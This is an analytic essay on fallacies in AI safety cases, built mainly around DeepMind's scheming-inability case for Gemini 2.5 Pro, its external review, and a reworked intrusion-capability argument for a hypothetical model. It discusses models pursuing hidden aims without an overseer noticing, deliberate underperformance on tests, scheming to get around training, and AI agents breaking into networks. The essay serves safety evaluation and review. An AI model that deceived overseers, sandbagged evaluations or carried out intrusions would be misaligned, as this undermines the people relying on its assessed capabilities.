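A term is vague if it has no clear boundary. A firm with five employees is a small company and one with 50,000 is not, but nobody can say exactly where small companies end. Almost every word is vague to some degree, so vagueness alone is not a fallacy. It becomes one if the conclusion depends on where the boundary lies and the writer doesn't say where that is. The claim that GPT-2 can't cause serious harm doesn't need a definition of "serious", because it is true on any reasonable reading of the word. A reviewer can test a vague claim by checking whether the evidence supports it on both the strictest and the loosest reasonable reading.

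A term is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. Equivocation is the fallacy of using such a term in one sense and later in another, so that the steps of an argument seem to connect when they don't. Greenwell and colleagues' 2006 paper lists vagueness, ambiguity and equivocation as separate linguistic fallacies but defines none of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts equivocation among the fallacies of ambiguity, and *Clarifying Arguments*, part of an online textbook, also treats it separately from vagueness. Distinguishing vagueness from equivocation is useful because a writer fixes a vague term by stating a boundary and an equivocation by using a different word for each meaning.

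The meaning of "cannot" can shift during an argument that a model, M, lacks a capability. At the start, "M cannot complete these tasks" may mean only that M did not complete them in 100 attempts. By the end, "M cannot break into a company's network" means that M would fail however anyone used it. If the developer writes "did not" for the first meaning, the argument becomes "M did not complete these tasks, so nobody could get M to break into a network", which plainly lacks the premise that the tests would have revealed the ability. A developer who states and defends that premise isn't equivocating, even if the conclusion is the same.

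### Inferring the whole from its parts

Greenwell and colleagues define fallacious composition as inferring a system's properties from those of its components without considering interactions that might violate those properties. Two children may together reach a shelf that neither can reach alone, because one can climb on the other's shoulders. The inference is sound for properties that interactions can't change. If each of a machine's ten parts weighs less than a kilogram, the machine weighs less than ten kilograms. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) proposes that "fallacy of composition" has at least three meanings, which people often confuse. A reviewer who uses the label should therefore say which interaction the argument leaves out.

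With an AI system, the interaction is often between the model and the software around it. Suppose that an intrusion has five stages and that M completes each of them half the time. With one try at each stage, it completes all five about 3% of the time. Now a user adds software that couldn't break into anything alone, but that saves M's progress and gives it up to five tries at each stage. If the tries are independent and failures have no consequences, M, itself unchanged, completes a given stage 97% of the time and the whole intrusion 85% of the time.

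### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contains a safety case about scheming. The case doesn't claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro has the aims its developers intended. It claims that the model would be unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing other aims, even if it had them. This spares DeepMind the harder task of establishing what the model's aims are. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

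1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own setting.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument is valid. Its first premise, that a schemer needs both stealth and awareness, is a necessity condition like the one for proxy tasks, so DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. Suppose that, given the test results, the model is 80% likely to lack stealth and 80% likely to lack awareness. If the two are independent, it is 96% likely to lack at least one. If a shared weakness in the tests could have produced both sets of failures, the probability is lower, down to 80% in the worst case.

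The reviewers dislike this structure and recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. In the same example, the probability that it lacks both is only 64%. Their advice makes sense if one doubts the first premise, because if either ability alone might be enough to cause severe harm, showing that the model lacks one of them does not rule out that harm.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, gives results from artificial tasks testing stealth and situational awareness. The stealth tasks required the model to pursue a hidden aim without an overseer noticing, and the awareness tasks required it to work out something about its own setting and act on it. Testers ran 50 trials with software that helped the model reason and plan. The model never succeeded at 8 of the 11 awareness tasks, and its best result on the other three was 42%. It did badly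 at three of the five stealth tasks but scored about 44% and 35% on the other two, similar to human performance. The report calls the risk of severe harm low because of the model's limited situational awareness, for which the results were clearer than for stealth.

### Four versions of one conclusion

DeepMind and Google state the conclusion in several ways. The wording from the safety case below comes from the external review.

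| Where it appears | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Safety case, diagram | The model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" |
| Safety case, abstract | The model is "almost certainly incapable" |
| Gemini report, section on Google's safety framework | The model is below the level at which Google couldn't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control |
| Gemini report, section on outside testing | The risk of severe harm is low |

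"Could not", "almost certainly" and "low" express different degrees of confidence, and a reader can't learn from any of them whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. The diagram also covers all severe harm, whereas the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. And a model could cost a company billions by mistake without undermining human control. These problems are closer to "drawing the wrong conclusion" than to equivocation in the strict sense, because the wording changes openly from one place to the next. In the framework's wording, the level also depends on what Google can rule out, so two teams with different evidence could correctly place the same model on different sides of it.

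The term "severe harm" is vague. According to the reviewers, the safety case never defines it. In a separate paper, DeepMind described severe harm as incidents that would significantly harm humanity. It said that a self-driving car crash would not qualify and the permanent destruction of humanity would, and it left society to decide about everything in between. The reviewers reply that the developer still has to say how much harm the safety case covers. They supplied their own threshold, based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

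How convincing the evidence is depends on what counts as severe harm. If it means a catastrophe for all humanity, the results are fairly reassuring, since Google reports that the model mostly failed to understand its environment and struggled with long-range planning. If one bad change to widely used software would count, a model might need much less of either ability to cause severe harm, so the same results are less reassuring.

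The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people rely on. This is ambiguity, because the term has two distinct readings. Choosing one would not have been enough, because the safety case also omitted key evidence about which teams would use the model, for what work, with what tools and under whose supervision.

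The name "Gemini 2.5 Pro" covers several versions too. DeepMind tested one from March, outside testers had one from May, and Google's conclusion extends to one from June. Google's model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, changed its naming to distinguish two of them. Applying the March test results to the June version would be equivocation if the shared name were the only justification, but Google gave another. It sets an alert threshold below each danger level and assumes that if a model stays under the threshold, models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the danger level. The reviewers question this assumption because developers spend the time between tests trying to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a product more useful. DeepMind limited its safety case to immediate successors within four months, so it does not cover the models of late 2026.

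### From "not reliably" to "could not"

The best awareness result shows how a claim that a model did not do something can turn into a claim that it cannot. The model succeeded at one of the tasks in about 21 of 50 trials. At that 42% rate, it would succeed at least once in three tries about 80% of the time. One can truthfully say that the model doesn't do this task reliably, but not that it cannot do it.

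DeepMind had to choose a pass rate below which a model counts as failing the tests as a whole, and it described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". A model below the pass rate has failed in the sense that it isn't reliable. The conclusion that it could not cause severe harm requires a stronger sense of failure, at least if one success would be enough to cause the harm. This is an equivocation on "fail", unless DeepMind shows that a schemer would have to succeed reliably. DeepMind may be able to show this, since a long covert plan with many steps would usually collapse if the model failed at more than half of them. But it would have to make that argument in the safety case, because the term "basic situational awareness" is too vague to settle whether reliability is required. A model that sometimes works out its situation arguably has the basic ability already.

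Ambiguity can also be harmless. Google DeepMind writes that the model "does not perform competently enough on both the stealth and situational awareness challenges". This can mean that the model fell short on both sets of tasks or on at least one. The argument holds on either reading, because it requires only that the model lack one of the abilities. The difference would matter to the reviewers, who want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both.

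### One component out of eleven

DeepMind published no description of the system that its employees would use, so the reviewers wrote their own. Their description lists eleven components: the people who set tasks and those who review the work; the software that runs the agent, assembles its prompts and stores its memory; the language model itself; the gateway to its tools; and the access rules, monitors, logs and procedures for handling incidents. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

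They do not use the term fallacious composition for this, and the fit is imperfect. In the standard form of the fallacy, someone checks all the parts but ignores how they interact, as the European airspace study did with its regions. DeepMind checked one part, which can be sound if that part is indispensable. A mechanic who finds that a car's engine is dead doesn't need to inspect the gearbox to know the car won't drive. DeepMind's inference has this form, and it succeeds if only the language model can supply stealth or situational awareness.

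The reviewers' best objection concerns situational awareness. A model's knowledge of its situation depends partly on information, some of which comes from prompts, tools and stored notes in real use. A model that couldn't have worked out a fact for itself may be able to use it once another component provides it. Most of DeepMind's tests also consisted of a single session, so they would miss anything the model learned gradually over many sessions. If combining the model with other components can supply the missing ability, testing the model alone doesn't show that the combination lacks it, and the charge of fallacious composition is fair.

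However, the claim that DeepMind tested only the language model is too strong. According to Google's report, the tested model had software for reasoning and planning, and some tasks placed it in an environment with tools and settings it could change. The reviewers themselves say elsewhere that the tests "mainly" covered the base model. More accurately, DeepMind tested one combination and drew a conclusion about another, which it had not described, so readers cannot tell how much the two differ.

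Oversimplification may be the better label, since DeepMind reasoned about a simplified picture in which a person prompts a model and checks the output. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same reviewers, uses the philosophical term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. DeepMind's picture might be true enough for a chatbot without memory or tools, but it would not be for an agent that works on a company's code for weeks.

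### How strongly the evidence supports each claim

Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking, for each claim, whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. As with the detection probability, the more often a model with the ability would fail a test, the weaker a failure is as evidence that the ability is missing.

The reviewers rated these comparisons on a scale with five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They didn't assign numbers because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too dependent on each other.

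| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly at the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The bottom row is weaker than the row above it because the same failures could have other explanations. Nine of the 11 awareness tasks follow a single pattern, so the reviewers count them as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tasks gave DeepMind's claim real support. They considered a third a poor guide because a model could fail it through bad planning. The model had done about as well as people on the remaining two, which they thought counted slightly against the claim.

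DeepMind's argument depends on the claim that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, but these ratings don't cover that claim. Suppose that weak confirmation justifies, for each ability, a 60% probability that the model lacks it. If the two claims are independent, the probability that it lacks at least one ability is 84%. Someone who inferred that the combined claim was weakly supported because each separate claim was would commit the fallacy of composition. But the two claims aren't independent. Deliberate underperformance, or the absence of memory and tools during testing, could have caused failures in both sets of tests, so the probability is between 60% and 84%.

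The reviewers say the exercise made them look at the evidence from several angles, but its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it only if time permits. This suggests that the ratings deserve less weight than the reasons behind them.

### Findings that fit the list badly

The reviewers' other main findings are spread across the catalogue of fallacies, and some fall outside it.

| Finding | Nearest fallacy | How well it fits |
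|---|---|---|
| Nine of 11 awareness tasks share one pattern | Unrepresentative sample | Well |
| The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for its claim about human oversight, but the text has only a short paragraph | Omission of key evidence | Well |
| DeepMind cites two sources as expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, and one of them also discusses failures that don't | Ignoring available counter-evidence | Partly, since those failures may not involve scheming |
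| DeepMind didn't show that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose | Arguing from ignorance | Partly, since DeepMind acknowledged the problem |
| No analysis of how rigorous the case needs to be, given the possible harm | None | Badly |
| No evidence about the company's procedures, staff competence or safety culture | None | Badly |

According to the last two findings, the safety case lacks things that aviation or nuclear engineers would expect. These omissions are not errors of reasoning, since DeepMind could fix them without correcting any inference. The reviewers also found many departures from the format they use for safety cases. Such a departure is not a fallacy, though it can hide one. For example, DeepMind attached its evidence directly to its claims, without a step explaining why the evidence supported them.

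### Checking the reviewers' own argument

The review appeared in April 2026. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, and some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them had helped develop. They had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a sensible way to correct for a developer's bias, but it can produce the opposite bias, so their arguments need the same scrutiny as the developer's.

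The reviewers' main counter-examples were two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. They conclude that severe harm doesn't require the stealth of the most skilled humans.

Knight Capital lost about $460 million, less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage probably qualifies. The reviewers put its losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, citing an article whose headline gives the figure as "up to £2.3bn".

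Neither accident involved scheming, so neither can refute the premise that scheming requires great stealth. The reviewers' CrowdStrike example does refute the claim in DeepMind's diagram that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But because the harm was accidental, the example doesn't refute the narrower claim in DeepMind's text that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company.

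DeepMind has little reason to object to this. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the diagram's broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, accidents are a fair test. Changing "all but the most skilled humans" to "humans" is also suppressed quantification, another of the linguistic fallacies listed by Greenwell and colleagues. A writer commits it by not saying whether a claim is about all, most or some.

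In an appendix, the reviewers add Société Générale as an example without giving details. They may mean the French bank's loss of about €4.9 billion in 2008, after one of its traders hid unauthorised bets. If so, it is a better example than either accident, because the trader acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was far above their threshold. But it may also support DeepMind's premise, because the trader might have been unusually good at concealment.

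The reviewers also make some of the errors discussed above. They write that "passing" an awareness test shows only that the model didn't act on awareness in that instance, but elsewhere they say that a model which lacks awareness fails the tests. They therefore use "passing" to mean doing badly on the test in one place and doing well on it in another. A careful reader can work out what they mean, so the slip does little damage. They are vaguer when they state that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, without saying whether this is per hour, per task or per year. If they mean per task, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to show it, and no capability test could support a safety case for such a system.

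The catalogue would not have helped them find these problems in their counter-examples, because Greenwell and colleagues left out errors that occur in refutations, such as "refuting the example". They reasoned that safety cases seldom contain refutations, but reviews of safety cases consist almost entirely of refutations.

### The best case for DeepMind

The reviewers list 20 defeaters for DeepMind's argument and mark ten that DeepMind had already noted. The ten include the possibilities that the tests were too hard or too specific, that better software or more honest effort from the model would have raised its scores, and that companies would supervise AI systems less closely than they supervise employees. DeepMind also admitted that its human baselines were few and noisy, and it released the tests for others to use. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit for a public justification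 of deploying an advanced model.

Google's evidence was also better than a record of failure alone. The model had many attempts and software to help it, and when it failed, it often couldn't find a credible strategy. For a task with no successes in 50 trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 5.8%. An outside group that tested a later version for scheming thought the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that the model, in the spring of 2025, was unlikely to carry out a long and complicated covert plan.

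Naming a defeater doesn't resolve it, though. DeepMind called its defeaters important but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, and the reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable. They hold that a finished safety case should have no unresolved defeaters. Applied strictly, this standard puts candid developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that had kept quiet about the ten defeaters would have seemed to have fewer problems. The reviewers do worry that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all.

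A defender might also say that the reviewers judged a research paper as if it were a deployment decision, and the reviewers admit that they couldn't tell which it was. When the paper appeared in May 2025, the public had been able to use the model for weeks, and Fortune (2025) had reported in April that its model card was missing. The reviewers found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, but the company dates that version to September 2025, four months after the paper. Google weakened this defence by citing the safety case in the model card and relying on the same kinds of test when it declared the model below the danger level.

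DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review doesn't include DeepMind's response to the draft, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, so readers can't tell whether it has evidence that would fill the gaps or accepts that they exist.

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues returned to the safety case. They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, and asked what the company's managers would have to understand before agreeing to this. In the paper's appendix, they withdrew the justification for relying on oversight that they had carried over into their argument. They also noted that developers don't currently provide safety cases for general-purpose models, though customers who build on those models would benefit from them. Even with such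 a safety case, the robotics company would have to describe its own system and test the model in it, since DeepMind can't know what tools, permissions and reviewers the model will have there.

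## What a list of fallacies catches, what it misses and how arguments are repaired

Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and testing such cases, and several of their findings matched no fallacy on the list. So it is fair to ask what a reviewer gains by learning the fallacies' names.

### What a name adds

Greenwell and colleagues argued in their 2005 report that developers can avoid fallacies only if they know about them, and regulators can find them only if they know how to look. The second point matters most for long documents. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to extract an argument from that much text may end up checking its presentation instead of its reasoning. A list of fallacies gives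 them specific errors to look for in the reasoning, even if they have never studied logic.

The name of a fallacy can also suggest how to repair the argument. For "fallacious composition", M's developer can test M together with the software that users will connect to it. For "equivocation", the writer can use a separate word for each of the two meanings. For "arguing from ignorance", the writer can describe the search for the capability.

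The evidence that a list of fallacies helps reviewers is weak. Greenwell and colleagues demonstrated their list on the three safety cases they had already studied, so the demonstration can't show whether the list helps with unfamiliar cases. A better test would be to give the list to half of a group of reviewers and compare how many flaws each half finds.

### Objections to the list

In Greenwell and colleagues' study, the two reviewers agreed on only 4 of 29 findings in one safety case. This disagreement matters less if the list of fallacies is used to search for flaws than if the number of fallacies is used as a score, because two reviewers who notice different flaws find more between them than either would alone. It also means that one reviewer finding no flaws gives a developer little assurance that there are none.

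Fallacy labels overlap, so one reviewer may call the inference from M's 100 failures a hasty generalisation, and another may call it an argument from ignorance. The first wants more varied tasks, and the second wants evidence that the tests would have revealed the ability if M had it. The label hardly matters if the reviewers write down what they want.

An argument can also be free of fallacies and have a false conclusion. If a bug in M's scoring script recorded successes as failures, the developer could reason correctly from 100 recorded failures that were really successes, and wrongly conclude that M lacks the capability. The list covers claims made without evidence but not evidence that is wrong, so somebody has to check the logs as well as the reasoning.

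*Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) objects that many examples of traditional fallacies look like good arguments. One example is inferring that a train doesn't stop at Hatfield because a complete timetable lists no stop there.

Yuan and Kelly prefer argument schemes. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning with a set of questions for testing whether a particular use of it is sound. They illustrate one, the argument from historical data, with a British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, when leaking fuel caught fire and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had classed fuel leaks as "improbable" from in-service records. The scheme's questions also apply to M's test results.

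| Question | Nimrod | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source credible? | The database might have missed minor leaks | Did the script record every success? |
| Do other sources agree? | Maintenance staff thought leaks were far more frequent | Did outside testers get the same result? |
| Does the figure justify the label? | Someone might dispute that so low a rate is "improbable" | Does 0 out of 100 justify "cannot"? |
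| Will the future resemble the past? | A clean record is no guarantee | Will users prompt M as the testers did? |
| Has anything changed? | Engineers had modified the aircraft to refuel in flight | Has M gained new tools or training? |

Yuan and Kelly think the accident might not have happened if someone had asked these questions. A developer can ask them while writing an argument, and without presuming that the argument is bad, whereas people usually apply a list of fallacies afterwards.

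That presumption underlies the last objection, which is that people can use a fallacy's name to dismiss an argument that needs only one more premise. Someone who says only "argument from ignorance" treats the missing premise as if it refuted the argument. M's developer may be able to supply that premise by showing that the tests would probably have revealed the ability. A reviewer who alleges a fallacy should therefore name the missing premise, and should withdraw the charge if the developer can support it.

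### Developers who want to release their product

The 2006 list by Greenwell and colleagues leaves out deliberate deception, but a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe even if its staff are honest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion people hope for affects what they look for and how they interpret it. A team that doesn't mean to mislead anyone might still choose proxy tasks on which its model performs unusually badly.

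A list of fallacies helps only with errors that are visible in the argument. A reviewer can see that the 20 tasks given to M are all alike, but not that the developer started with 30 and dropped the 10 that M solved.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that the writers of a case attack it first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then by outsiders. They compare these critics to a prosecutor whose bias offsets that of the defence lawyer. They also cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. The comparison with a court is imperfect because an AI developer often decides what outside reviewers see, whereas a prosecutor can obtain evidence that the defence would rather withhold.

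### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Reviewers who search for defeaters start from the particular argument instead of a general list, so they may find a faulty scoring script as well as faulty reasoning. But they can't easily tell when to stop. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes counting resolved defeaters as a simple way to report progress. If M's developer has resolved six out of eight, the score is 6|8. The score doesn't show whether the other two are trivial or fatal.

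Assurance 2.0 is a three-stage method that combines the search for defeaters with stricter rules for the argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set it out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), and Barrett and colleagues applied a later version to Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template.

The developer first writes a positive case in which every reasoning step is deductive. To conclude from M's failures that M cannot break into a network, the developer needs the necessity condition that anything able to break in would complete at least one of the tasks. The developer has to state this condition as a separate premise, called a side-claim, and justify it. If the side-claim depends on specialist knowledge, for example about how intrusions unfold, the developer can set out that knowledge as a separate theory and argue that the theory applies to M.

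Test results can't prove a claim deductively, so they have to meet a threshold of credibility instead. One way to weigh them is by how much they should change a reader's mind. Even if M's tests had a detection probability of 0.9, a reviewer already 95% confident that M lacks the capability would gain less than five percentage points of confidence from them, so the reviewer's high final confidence would rest mostly on other reasons.

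In the second stage, the developer and its critics look for defeaters and build a case for or against each one. A claim affected by a defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until someone refutes the defeater or the developer changes the argument or the system to deal with it. In the third stage, the developer lists the minor doubts that remain, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the risk from each.

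Side-claims make the writer state a premise that a reviewer would otherwise have to notice was missing, which is the method's main advantage over a list of fallacies. The method doesn't make the premise true, and Bloomfield and Rushby set no general threshold for evidence. Barrett and colleagues also had difficulty at the third stage. The template relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of cyberattack, and the risk that monitoring will miss an attack nobody has yet imagined is hard to assess.

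### Confidence as a number

Barrett and colleagues also tried to express confidence in the argument as a probability. They used a small part of the template, filled in with invented details. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim is about the developer's response time, so the results don't measure how well capability tests support a claim of incapability.

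The claim depends on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and they take the system offline within one more. Each of the three has its own evidence and a side-claim, and a further side-claim is that there are no delays between the steps. Barrett and colleagues gave these seven premises hypothetical probabilities between 60% and 90%.

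They combined the probabilities in two ways. The product method multiplies all seven and gives 17%. The sum-of-doubts method adds the chances that each premise is false and subtracts the total from 100%. Those chances total 150%, so the result is negative and counts as zero. For either method to give 95%, each premise would have to be about 99.3% certain. With 50 premises at that level, the product method would give only 70%.

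The product method is correct only if the premises are independent. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit that holds however the premises are related, although Barrett and colleagues say that it also assumes independence. Without assuming independence, their seven probabilities are compatible with any result from 0 to 60%, the probability of the weakest premise. Both methods also put thorough developers at a disadvantage, since every uncertain premise they state lowers the result.

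One possible source of real probabilities is the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of each other's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues tried a version that replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered up to five times, stopping once their estimates roughly agreed. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own.

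The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the possibility that evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around further training. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the answers varied little. But 50 copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent people.

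Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using such totals only to compare versions of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues agree. In their example, refuting a doubt about whether monitoring detects attacks in time would raise confidence from 17% to 25%. Refuting a doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown procedure under pressure would raise it only to 20%. A developer with limited time can use this comparison to decide which doubt to investigate first. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods in general and one had a positive view.

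### What software can check

Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed writing all or part of a safety argument in formal notation. None gave substantial evidence that this brings the benefits its authors hoped for.

A computer can check an argument's form. It can detect a conclusion that appears among its own premises, premises that contradict each other, or an argument that affirms the consequent. It can't tell what the words refer to. In Graydon's example, a program contains the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and deduces that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person can see that "bank" has two meanings.

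A developer could also give a proof checker the rule "whatever fails these 20 tasks cannot break into a network", and the checker would accept everything that follows from it. So people still have to review the premises and how the argument uses them. Formal notation may make this review harder, because many managers and safety assessors can't read it.

Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2016 to detect some informal fallacies by looking for missing premises. Engineers would write their claims in a fixed vocabulary based on the whole-airspace study. If an argument concluded that a system is safe because its parts are safe, the software would check for a premise that the parts don't interact. If that premise were missing, it would report a fallacy of composition.

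A similar rule for proxy substitution would flag any argument from "M fails the proxy" to "M lacks the capability" that omits the premise that any system with the capability would pass the proxy. The rule would flag the argument about M, but it would accept it once the developer added that premise, even if the premise were false.

Language models can review arguments written in ordinary prose. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into prompts and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they sometimes made things up or gave comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

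They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. None of these scores measures the share of an argument's flaws that a reviewer finds, and a developer would need to know that share before relying on a review that finds no flaws. Current models would probably write better reviews than those four, which date from 2025 or earlier, but someone would still have to measure how many flaws they miss. Other researchers have used language models to suggest defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to judge the quality of the suggestions.

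In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues warned that AI-generated safety documents may seem coherent even if nobody understands the system they describe. They want decision-makers to state what they understand about a decision and to show that they can explain, predict and challenge the reasoning behind it. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them.

### What AI developers have borrowed from safety engineering

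In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argue more broadly that AI safety cases differ so much from those in other industries that they may lose the benefits of the method. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because they reduced its dangers throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. In AI safety cases, people tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong.

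Feakins and his co-authors also find mistakes in how AI researchers use the engineers' notation. The template by Goemans and colleagues, for instance, supports its claim about novel cyberattacks directly with evidence and gives no argument to connect the two. Feakins's group worries that such safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. If AI researchers recommend safety cases because these have worked elsewhere, but leave out the methods that made them work, the recommendation rests on a faulty analogy, though the group doesn't use that term.

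The complaint about finished models applies especially to claims of incapability, which usually rest on a record of failed tests. What should replace that record is harder to say. An account of careful decisions could strengthen the argument that M is unable to break into a network, though it couldn't show this by itself. For example, if M's developer had removed code for cyberattacks from the training data, it would have a reason independent of the tests to expect M to fail.

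*Clear, Compelling Arguments* sketches an example of a better safety case, which covers development and later monitoring as well as release. To support the claim that a system will not lead to catastrophe, the sketch considers two hazards, which would be enough only if there were no others.

### Model M's argument rewritten

M's developer needs more evidence to repair its argument, so rewording it won't be enough. Suppose the developer runs new tests. It writes a program that generates practice networks of 5 to 50 machines, with software and mistakes common in small companies. It makes the task easier than breaking into a real network by leaving out defenders and giving M a hint whenever M gets stuck. M gets one attempt at each of 299 networks and completes none. Six security specialists complete every network they try, and a stronger AI model completes more than 90% of the networks with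 the same tools and grader.

Two outside teams then spend a month trying other prompts, other tools and larger computing budgets, without success. To measure the teams' skill, the developer also gives them ten copies of M that it has trained to carry out intrusions in response to unusual prompts. The teams find the ability in eight.

The developer can now argue as follows:

1. The October version of M completed none of 299 networks drawn at random from a stated family. With 95% confidence, its success rate on that family is below 1% with the tools and budget used.
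2. The practice networks are easier than real ones, so M would succeed no more often against a real small company.
3. Two outside teams found no way to make M succeed, and the same teams found a hidden ability in eight out of ten test copies.
4. M gained access to one machine in 31 of the 299 runs but never reached a second. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked in large numbers, some with very large budgets, so the claim covers only single copies of M on an ordinary budget.
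5. So for the next six months, a user without expert help is unlikely to succeed in more than one in 100 attempts to break into a small company's network with M. The claim expires early if anyone reports a completed intrusion, if M gets new tools or training, or if a new technique doubles the number of runs in which it gains access to a machine.

| Change | Fallacy it removes | Doubt that remains |
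|---|---|---|
| Narrower claim, with a rate instead of "cannot" | Drawing the wrong conclusion; equivocation | The claim says nothing about experts or groups of agents |
| Stated family of networks, sampled at random | Unrepresentative sample | Some companies' networks fall outside the family |
| Upper bound from 299 separate networks | Insufficient sample size | At a rate of 1%, attacks on 1,000 companies would succeed about ten times |
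| Evidence that the practice networks are easier | Proxy substitution | Something about them may hinder M but not people or the stronger model |
| Documented search by teams with a known record | Arguing from ignorance | An ability that M acquired by itself may be harder to find than one the developer trained into it |
| Disclosure of the 31 partial successes and the Hugging Face attack | Omission of key evidence; ignoring available counter-evidence | A person might finish an intrusion that M had begun |
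| Expiry date and early triggers | Unrepresentative sample, if the developer relied on old tests | The developer may not hear about a new technique in time |

The teams' record is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight finds out of ten are compatible with a detection probability anywhere from 44% to 97%. Suppose a reviewer thought it 30% likely that M had an ability the standard tests had missed. The outside teams' failure to find one should lower this to about 8% if the detection probability is 80%, but only to 19% if it is 44%.

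The new argument might score lower than the original under the product method, because the developer now states premises that it had left out. It is still the better argument, since a reviewer can challenge each of those premises and the developer has evidence for them.

The developer has also dropped the original argument's last step, that M cannot cause the harm that intrusions do, because 299 failed intrusions are no evidence about other harmful uses, such as helping experts. To claim that M is safe to release, the developer would have to test for those uses separately or show that its safeguards prevent them.
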